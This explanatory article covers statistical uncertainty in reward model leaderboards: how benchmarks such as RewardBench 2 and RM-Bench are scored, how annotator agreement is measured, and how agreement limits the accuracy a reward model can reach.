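# Annotator agreement ceilings and statistical uncertainty in reward model leaderboards

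## What a reward model leaderboard measures and where its uncertainty comes from

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score, where a higher score means a better answer. Developers use these scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards answers that people favour. They also use them to filter training data and to choose among several answers to one prompt (best-of-N sampling). Reward model leaderboards rank these models by how often their scores agree with the labels in a test set. Models ranked next to each other often differ by about a point, and some of that difference is noise.

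Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected"; the label may come from a person, from another language model or from an automatic check. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers determine the probability that the first is the better one:

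P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training adjusts the model to give the chosen answers in its data a high probability of being preferred. That probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, r₁ − r₂, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable.

Leaderboards therefore use accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the labelled answer highest. Suppose a test set has four preference pairs. The first prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives 2.1 to "Canberra" (chosen) and 0.4 to "Sydney" (rejected), which is a win. On the other three pairs, it gives the chosen and rejected answers 5.0 and 4.9, −0.3 and −1.9, and 1.2 and 1.5. It wins three of the four pairs, so its accuracy is 75%. The win by 0.1 counts as much as the win by 1.7. A model that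 scored answers at random would get about 50%.

### The main test sets

Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first leaderboard of this kind, in 2024. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Ai2's announcement gives the same rule as the example above, counting a win whenever the chosen answer gets the higher score. According to the *RewardBench* paper, one answer in each pair is better for "subtle, but verifiable reasons", such as a bug in the other answer's code or a wrong fact. By 2025, scores had little room left to rise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists several older models at 94 or 95%.

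Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% come from real chatbot conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the right answer above all three, so random scoring yields 25% accuracy.

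| Domain | Prompts | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models on which answers are accurate |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program that checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a check of every item by hand |
| Safety | 450 | A language model with a rubric for when to refuse, plus a hand check of half the items |
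| Focus | 495 | Construction: the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Questions with several right answers, written and checked by hand |

Ties needs its own score because a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one must exceed the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" −1.0 meets both. A model that gives them 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2 meets only the first, because its gap between red and green (2.5) is larger than its gap between green and brown (0.3).

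The final RewardBench 2 score is a macro-average, the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so each item in a small domain carries more weight than one in a large domain. One more correct item in Precise Instruction Following raises the final score by 0.10 points, compared with 0.03 points in Focus.

RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether style interferes with a reward model's judgment of content. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 programming prompts in the benchmark. The answers come in several styles, so a short correct answer may be paired with a long, detailed wrong one. The benchmark reports pairwise accuracy at three levels (Easy, Normal and Hard), and the headline figure is their unweighted mean. That mean can hide poor performance at one level. In a table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026),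 Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 67.6 but scores 88.9, 71.9 and 42.1 on the three levels, which puts its Hard accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts, one labelled by human votes and the other by automatic checks of correctness. For the human-preference part, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the user chose. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, and automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, determine which answers are right.

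### The size of the gaps

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, published 30 September 2026) compares 21 models. These are the seven highest scores on RewardBench 2, with the same models' scores on two other test sets.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
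| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 65.9 | 52.3 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 60.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 57.2 |

Adjacent models in the RewardBench 2 column are at most 1.5 points apart, except for one gap of 2.8. Models further down the ranking are even closer. On PPE human preference, eight of the 21 models score between 62.1 and 63.1. The order also depends heavily on the test set. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for second place on RewardBench 2 but comes last on PPE human preference.

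The comparison does not cover every strong model. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports a RewardBench 2 score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, well above every score in the table. Still, close scores at the top are not unusual. In the ranking that Malik and colleagues published with the benchmark in June 2025, the top eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 as judges, scored between 75.3 and 77.2. The order within that group means little because the standard error of each average is roughly one point (see the section on confidence intervals).

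### Preferences and right answers

A PPE vote records what one person preferred, whereas a label in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench or the correctness part of PPE marks one answer as right, or at least better for a reason that someone could check. Malik and colleagues chose correctness because they regard preferences as too subjective to be a training target. Frick and colleagues also wanted votes, since votes reflect how people use language models in practice, and they avoided labels from language model judges, which may add their own biases.

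When a score is read as a measure of correctness, 100% is possible in principle and means that the reward model made no mistakes on the test set, provided every label is right. If some labels are wrong, a flawless model scores below 100%, and a model that reaches 100% has reproduced the labeling errors.

When the test labels are individual votes, 100% is not a sensible target. Suppose that 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and that the test set records the vote of one user drawn at random. A reward model that scores A higher will match that vote 70% of the time, and no model that sees only the prompt and the two answers can do better on average. The best expected score on the whole test set is the average of these majority shares, which may be far below 100%. A later section shows how to estimate it. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair, Wang and colleagues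 found annotators on opposite sides in 45.64% of the examples. The 70.6 in the table above could therefore be close to the limit for PPE or some way short of it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The distinction between preference and correctness is not always sharp. The Factuality labels in RewardBench 2 rely on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. The Safety labels follow a policy about when a chatbot should refuse. Malik and colleagues left out the categories where that policy is most open to debate, but the remaining labels are still partly a matter of convention.

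### Three sources of random error

Random error is the part of a score that would come out differently, in no predictable direction, if someone repeated the measurement.

The labels are one source of uncertainty. A different user might have voted the other way on the same pair, and even a careful annotator sometimes makes mistakes.

Another source of uncertainty is the choice of test items. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons at random, cleaned them, and sampled 16,038 from what was left. They point out that anyone with access to the platform's data could repeat the collection at any time. A second draw would contain different prompts, so every reward model would score slightly higher or lower.

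Scores also vary between training runs and can vary between evaluation runs. A random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so the same recipe with a new seed produces a different model with a different score. In evaluation, an ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, but a language model that writes out a verdict may reach a different one on a second run. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) therefore reports the average of three runs for its judges.

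Which of these sources of uncertainty belong in an error bar depends on the question. The narrowest question is how many of the recorded labels one checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) matched on these items. For an ordinary reward model, the answer is a count with no sampling error, and for a judge, only the variation between evaluation runs matters. Label noise matters when the question is how often the checkpoint picks the answer that most people prefer, or the one that is correct, because the recorded label can be wrong about either.

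Someone who plans to download and use a reward model wants to know how that checkpoint would do on items similar to those in the test set. The choice of test items then also contributes error, and for most users it is the main source.

A research paper usually makes a claim about a training recipe. Wang and colleagues, for example, compare their new type of reward model with ArmoRM, an older model trained on the same data. Their model averages 66.2 over six test scores, while ArmoRM averages 62.3, and they attribute the difference to the design of the component that produces the reward score. Because this claim is about the design in general, its uncertainty comes from variation between training runs as well as from the choice of test items and the labels. Testing a single checkpoint for each recipe gives no estimate of the variation between runs, however many test items there are.

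### Systematic error

Systematic error pushes a score in one direction, and adding more items of the same kind does not remove it. Ten times as many items will only shrink the error bar around the wrong value.

JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs, provides an example. Its knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) removed the instruction and the repeated letters from the 154 items and rescored five Skywork models. Four lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The Skywork-Reward-V2 version trained on the most data lost 13.6 points, going from 80.5 to 66.9, and fell behind a version trained on less data. Wang reads this as a sign of overfitting to the template, though he grants that the test is indirect. Since all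 five models lost some accuracy, part of the drop may come from changing the text. Even so, adding a thousand new questions with the old template would only have confirmed the score of 80.5, without showing that it depended on the wording.

Labels can also be systematically wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find labels that are probably wrong. They traced many of these to mechanical labelling rules, which repeat the same mistake wherever they apply. One reward model, a Llama-based 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, agreed with the detected errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that either benchmark material leaked into its training data or its developers tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Its score overstates its quality in either case, but the responses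 alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Scores also depend on which language models wrote the test answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A test set with answers from only one or two language models could therefore favour reward models built on them, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20.

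Scores also differ systematically when researchers compute or report them differently. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 items for developing its method, so its "RewardBench 2" average covers five domains and is not comparable with a six-domain score. Malik and colleagues list the best result across training settings and seeds for each combination of base model and training data. Because results are noisy, the best of several tends to be higher than the score a new run with the same setup would get.

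The scores reported for ArmoRM show how much such choices can matter. Liu and colleagues give it 69.2 on RM-Bench and 59.7 on JudgeBench, while Wang and colleagues give the same checkpoint 67.7 and 53.2. ArmoRM returns the same scores every time, so the 6.5-point difference on JudgeBench almost certainly comes from the set-up. Zhilin Wang notes that Liu and colleagues average JudgeBench by category, whereas the official score pools all items, which may explain part of the difference. With the figures from Liu and colleagues, ArmoRM's average over the six test scores would be 63.5 instead of 62.3, and the lead Wang and colleagues report for their own model over it would fall from 3.9 points to 2.7.

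## Measuring how often annotators agree

Most preference test sets keep one label per item. That label shows which answer won but not how often another person would have picked the other one. The Chatbot Arena votes in PPE are an extreme case because each user votes on their own prompt. Estimating the noise in such labels requires more labels on the same items.

### Collecting the labels

Agreement is best measured on a random subset of the test items. It depends on how far apart the two answers are in quality, so a hand-picked subset can be misleading. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's early work on summaries of Reddit posts, researchers on the project agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one. *The Impact of Preference Agreement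 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two pairs from that dataset, one on which 22 people split 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 chose the same summary.

The subset also has to be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80% from a blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. That is about 67 pairs, so the standard error is roughly five percentage points. *TaP* (2025) also reports human agreement close to 80%, but on 300 random samples, which gives a standard error of a little over two points.

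The next step is to have at least two people label each item, or three if you also want a majority. They should come from the population whose preferences the score is meant to reflect, because experts and ordinary users can disagree. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two groups differ substantially on individual items.

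Screening also narrows the population of annotators. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, required annotators to have a degree, a prior approval rating above 99% and at least nine correct answers on ten easy comparisons. Such a screen should remove careless people, but it does not guarantee higher agreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time.

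Annotators should work alone. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies without discussing the hard cases, because discussion would have given them shared interpretations that were not in the written instructions. Discussion can raise agreement substantially. On the summarisation project, agreement among researchers rose to about 95% after they talked the comparisons over, so labels collected after a discussion are weak evidence of how a single annotator would vote.

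Randomising the order of the two responses separately for each annotator makes the agreement figure more reliable, because a shared habit of favouring the second response raises agreement when everyone sees the same order. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour whatever they read last. Randomising the order for each annotator would also make it easy to distinguish these explanations.

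Researchers should decide in advance whether annotators may rate two answers as equal, and should keep the raw responses either way. HelpSteer2 did not allow equal ratings, in order to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice.

The final step is to give some of the items back to the same people after a few days or weeks, with the order of the answers swapped and their earlier choices hidden. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for ratings of how similar two responses are. It also included catch items, which were pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 of these judgments, so they were evidently paying attention.

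A long project also needs a check for drift, a gradual change in the criteria annotators apply. The summarisation team included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches and checked whether annotators' preferences shifted. Storing the annotator's identity with every label is also useful, because without it nobody can work out which annotators disagree with each other or whether one annotator labels the same item differently at different times. Few public preference datasets with several labels per item include this information.

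### Five statistics from thirty votes

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each choose between answers A and B for each of ten items. An expert labels the same items, and Ana labels them again a week later.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | A | A |
| Ben | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Cleo | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | B | B |
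| Expert | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Ana, a week later | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | B | A | B |

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two randomly drawn annotators give the same item the same label. For an item with n labels, of which a are for A and b are for B, the estimate is

agreement = (a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

This gives 1 for a unanimous item and 1/3 for a two-to-one split. The table has five of each, so pairwise agreement is 66.7%. For the summaries on which people split 11 to 11, the formula gives 47.6%.

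Agreement with the majority is the share of votes that match the most popular label for their item. Here it is 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. This is higher than pairwise agreement partly because each vote helps form the majority it is compared with. Three people flipping coins would average 75% agreement with the majority, but only 50% pairwise agreement. HREF uses leave-one-out agreement, which compares each label only with the majority of the other annotators. With three annotators, leave-one-out agreement equals pairwise agreement, here 66.7%, if a label gets half a point whenever the other two annotators split.

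Agreement with an expert can be measured for individual votes or for the majority label. Of the 30 individual votes, 21 match the expert's label (70%), while the majority label matches it on eight of the ten items (80%). Combining votes cancels some individual noise, so a combined label often matches an outside judge better than a single vote does. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that a language model judge has not necessarily outperformed two experts when it agrees with their average more than they agree with each other, because the average is less noisy than either expert's ratings. On item 5, the expert disagrees with all three annotators. No agreement statistic can show who is right; that requires an audit of the item, which a later section covers.

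Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana chose A on seven of the ten items and Ben on six. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. They actually agreed on seven items, so κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.20 for Ana and Cleo and 0.40 for Ben and Cleo. For graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

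Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators at once, and items may have missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the label distribution)

Observed disagreement is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333. Of the 30 votes, 18 are for A and 12 are for B, so two votes drawn at random from the whole table differ with probability 2 × 18 × 12 / (30 × 29) = 0.497. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333 / 0.497 = 0.33.

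Kappa and alpha depend on how evenly the labels are spread. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. When annotators must choose A or B and the answer order is random, the labels split roughly evenly and chance agreement is close to 50%. Kappa is then about 2p − 1, where p is the pairwise agreement, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which looks much worse to someone who reads both as percentages.

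The same thirty votes therefore give five correct measures of agreement: 67%, 83%, 70%, 80% and 0.33. The next section uses pairwise agreement to calculate the highest expected accuracy a reward model could achieve.

### Counting ties

When annotators can mark ties, the agreement rate also depends on how ties are scored. Suppose Ana had marked items 7 and 9 as ties. She and Ben would still give the same label on seven of the ten items, for an exact agreement of 70%. Giving half a point for each tie would raise agreement to 80%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) uses this half-point rule and reports agreement of 0.72 on 119 examples. Counting only opposite choices as disagreement would give 90%, and dropping the two ties would leave seven matches out of eight, or 87.5%.

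The choice can matter even more in real data. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators comparing research ideas agreed exactly 44% of the time, but agreement was 90% when only opposite choices counted as disagreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports human agreement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models, as 63% with ties included and 81% without them. Random guessing would give 33% in the first case and 50% in the second, so part of the 18-point difference comes from having fewer options.

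### When one person labels twice

Ana changed her mind on items 7 and 10, so she agreed with herself on 80% of the items. Two different annotators agreed on 67%. The gap between these figures shows how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

Let q be the probability that a particular person picks answer A each time they label a particular item. Someone with q = 0.9 will give the same label twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two people with probabilities q₁ and q₂ will agree with probability q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Averaged over the population, self-agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of q across people. If everyone has the same q, the gap is zero, even if each person is inconsistent.

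In the example, two annotators disagree 33% of the time. Of those 33 percentage points, 20 come from annotators being inconsistent with themselves and 13 from stable differences between them. A real estimate would average over several people who relabel items, not just Ana. It would also assume that they don't remember their earlier choices, since memory makes people look more consistent than they are.

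Annotators can often contradict their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Where they had first called a response "slightly better", they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 cases (59%), not far from the 50% expected by chance. With so few people and comparisons, the exact rates are uncertain.

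Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, come close to measuring how often annotators disagree with themselves and with each other on the same data. They took 720 items from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and had students rate the responses one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between them. The preferences implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choices 60% of the time, while two students' direct choices matched 59% of the time. Inconsistency within individual students could explain almost all the disagreement, although the change of format probably lowered the first figure, and weighted kappa shows a wider gap (0.50 within students and 0.40 between them).

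Asking the same person several times averages out their inconsistency, but stable differences between people remain. A narrower question may reduce those differences. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Agreement on the overall preference may have been lower because people weigh helpfulness against safety differently, although the separate questions may also be easier to answer.

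### Published figures

The table below gives agreement figures from the papers that measured them. Entries from before 2025 are of historical interest, because the answers came from much weaker language models. The two more recent sources are *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), which introduces a dataset called UPHELD. UPHELD's annotators rated a language model's turn in a conversation for its reasonableness and for how closely it matched a human-written turn, so its figure is not for A-or-B preferences.

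| Data and source | Annotators and labels | Statistic and result | Ties and contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020, history) | OpenAI's annotators and researchers; 64,832 judgments in the dataset | Pairwise agreement: 72% between annotators, 73% between researchers, 77% between the two groups | Dropped cases of indifference |
| Instruction following, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022, history) | One screened and one unscreened group | Pairwise agreement: 72.6 ± 1.5% screened, 77.3 ± 1.3% unscreened | No tie rule given with the figures |
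| MT-Bench, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023, history) | 58 people, mostly graduate students; 721 votes with ties, 479 without | Pairwise agreement: 63% with ties, 81% without | Reported both ways |
| HH-RLHF sample, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) | 33 students; two labels on each of 720 items | Exact agreement 59%; no opposite choices 81%; weighted kappa 0.40; alpha 0.40 | Kept |
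| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Three to five annotators per pair; 9,125 pairs after the first filter | Quadratic-weighted kappa: 0.489 raw, 0.878 after all filters | No tie option; dropped outlying labels, contested pairs and pairs averaging zero |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Three to five annotators per pair; 40,476 pairs | Quadratic-weighted kappa: 0.890 | Dropped outlying labels and contested pairs; kept pairs averaging zero |
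| UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues (2026) | Five annotators per turn; 153,578 labels | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.33; all five agreed on about 25% of items | Kept |

Chatbot Arena is missing from the table because it collects only one vote per item, so agreement between people can't be measured. The HH-RLHF row comes from a later relabelling. Gooding and Mansoor describe agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers in the original project as poor.

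Secondary sources often omit details needed to use these numbers. For example, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports 76% for summarisation as "human agreement with the collected preferences". The original source gives three figures, one for each of three pairings of people, and none of them is 76%.

Agreement percentages measured on old test sets also do not apply to new ones. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in win rate between the two compared models widened. Human agreement on a benchmark that pairs GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B is therefore a poor predictor of human agreement on one where two strong models wrote the answers.

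### How filtering raises agreement

The HelpSteer figures are much higher than the rest, mostly because of filtering. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). Labels of −2, 1, 2 and 2 would become 1, 2 and 2, which drops the only vote for the first response and makes the pair count as strong agreement. They also removed the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest labels were more than two points apart. These two steps raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing the 22% of samples with a rounded average of zero raised it to 0.878.

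The HelpSteer3 paper compares its agreement score of 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2. But the 9,125 HelpSteer2 samples it lists seem to include those with an average of zero, and the original figure with those samples included is 0.843. HelpSteer3's 0.890 also includes such samples, so 0.843 is probably the fairer comparison.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three experts judge whether the first answer was better, the second was better or the two were about equal. The researchers left individual labels unchanged but excluded comparisons on which all three experts differed or the majority chose "equal".

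This rule can raise measured agreement without any expert changing a vote. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three experts judge 100 comparisons. On 45, all three choose the same answer. On 30, two choose the same answer and the third differs. On another 15, two say "equal" and one picks an answer, and on the last 10 all three differ. Pairwise agreement is (45 + 30/3 + 15/3 + 0) / 100 = 60%. The rule removes the last 25 comparisons, which raises agreement to (45 + 30/3) / 75 = 73%.

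Clearer instructions, by contrast, change how annotators vote. During pilot studies, Yasunaga and his co-authors told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. The share of correctness judgments on which all three annotators agreed then rose from 0.61 to 0.75, though they were answering a narrower question.

Dropping contested items can be sensible when the goal is a set of reliable labels, but agreement on the remaining items is a poor predictor of how often new annotators would agree. *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, uses a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. For an item with a majority share of 60%, three random annotators will all choose the same answer with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so more than a quarter of such items would pass this filter. Agreement on those that pass is 100% by construction, but two new annotators would agree on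 them only 52% of the time.

An evaluator who filters items should therefore report agreement before filtering and the share of items removed, then collect fresh labels on a random sample of the remaining items. Only the fresh labels show how much people disagree about the items in the final test set.

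## From annotator agreement to the highest achievable score

If two annotators agree on 73% of items, the highest score a reward model can achieve against their votes is between 73% and 84%. Where it falls in that range depends on whether people disagree a little on every item or a lot on some of them, and two votes per item are not enough to tell.

The agreement ceiling is the highest expected accuracy any model could reach against labels made by a given procedure. It depends on whether each label is one person's vote or the majority of several.

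### Bounds for single votes

Suppose each item has two answers, annotators vote independently and cannot choose a tie, and the benchmark label is the vote of one annotator drawn at random. For each item, let the majority share m be the fraction of the annotator population that prefers the more popular answer, so m lies between 1/2 and 1.

As the first section explained, no model can do better on average than to pick the popular answer every time, which matches the label with probability m. The ceiling is therefore the average majority share:

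C = E[m]

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) expresses this quantity as an error rate, the average of 1 − m, which statisticians call the Bayes error.

Two randomly drawn annotators agree when both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, so pairwise agreement is

a = E[m² + (1 − m)²]

To connect the two, let d = 2m − 1. This is the popular answer's lead in the vote, 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous item. Substituting m = (1 + d)/2 gives

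C = (1 + E[d]) / 2 and a = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. That makes E[d²] at most E[d], and so a ≤ C. For the other side, the variance of d cannot be negative, so E[d]² is at most E[d²], which equals 2a − 1. Taking the square root gives the upper bound:

a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With pairwise agreement a = 0.73, √(2a − 1) = √0.46 ≈ 0.678, so the ceiling lies between 73% and (1 + 0.678)/2 ≈ 84%. Both ends are possible. If annotators are unanimous on 46% of items and evenly split on the other 54%, pairwise agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%, and the best model also gets 73% because it can only guess on the even splits. If 84% of annotators choose the majority answer on every item, pairwise agreement is also 73%, but the best model gets 84%.

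Ana, Ben and Cleo had a pairwise agreement of 66.7% on the ten items they labelled, which puts the ceiling between 67% and 79%. This range does not include sampling error, which is large with ten items.

This ceiling applies to the single votes in PPE, but how often PPE's voters agree is unknown, and agreement rates from other datasets imply different ceilings. If PPE's voters agreed as often as the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* did on overall preference (61.65%), the ceiling would be between 62% and 74%, and the best of the 21 models, with the score of 70.6 quoted earlier, would be close to it. If they agreed as often as the MT-Bench annotators did without ties (81%), that model would be at least ten points below the ceiling.

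No model's expected accuracy can exceed the ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 70.6% unless leaked votes or luck inflated that score. Inverting the upper bound then shows that the voters' pairwise agreement is at least (1 + 0.412²)/2, or 58.5%.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, instead bound how often the average annotator could match a true label that nobody observes. Their bound is √a, or 85.4% for a = 0.73, if we leave out each annotator's agreement with themselves. For two answers, the bound above is slightly tighter and also applies to their question, because a random annotator matches any fixed choice with probability at most m.

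√a has the advantage of holding for any number of options. With four answers per item, the exact upper limit is (1 + √(3(4a − 1)))/4. At a = 0.73 this is 85%, reached when one answer gets 85% of the votes and the other three get 5% each.

### Scoring above human agreement

A reward model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without cheating or any error in the evaluation. On an item where 84% of people prefer the same answer, two people agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, because either of them may side with the minority. A model that always picks the majority answer disagrees only with people in the minority, so it matches 84% of votes.

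Many researchers have assumed that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. This was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016). Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list many later papers and lecture notes that repeat the claim, although a 2017 review had already found 20 systems that exceeded the supposed bound.

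Richie and colleagues tested the claim with simulated annotators. Two annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a number attached to each item. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators.

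The formulas above explain the size of that difference. In this set-up, pairwise agreement is about 59% and E[m] is about 67.5%. With evenly split labels, 67.5% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.35, so the model had essentially reached the ceiling.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds, made them more or less consistent, and hid from the model one of the variables they used. Different thresholds widened the model's advantage, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. Across 27 combinations of settings, the annotators beat the model only once, when they had identical thresholds, were at their most consistent and relied most on the hidden variable. In that comparison, the model always gave the same answer to the same item. When its answers also varied randomly, it lost more often.

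Older systems often missed much of what annotators responded to, so they usually scored below human agreement. This may have made human agreement look like a true upper limit.

### Labels made by majority vote

Many benchmarks collect several votes per item and keep the majority. This removes some noise from the label and raises the ceiling. With three votes, the label is the popular answer whenever at least two of the three voters choose it, which happens with probability

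m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

If m is 0.84 on every item, the ceiling is 84% for one vote, about 93% for the majority of three and 97% for the majority of five. Adding only a second vote doesn't raise the ceiling if a coin toss settles disagreements, because the label is still the popular answer with probability m² + m(1 − m) = m.

How much extra votes raise the ceiling depends on how disagreement is distributed across items. Extra votes don't help on an item where the population is evenly split, because the majority is still equally likely to go either way. In the example with 46% unanimous items and 54% even splits, the ceiling stays at 73% however many people vote. The lower bound in every row of this table is therefore the pairwise agreement, and only the upper bound changes with extra votes.

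| Pairwise agreement, and lowest possible ceiling | Highest ceiling, one vote | Highest ceiling, majority of three | Highest ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% | 95% |
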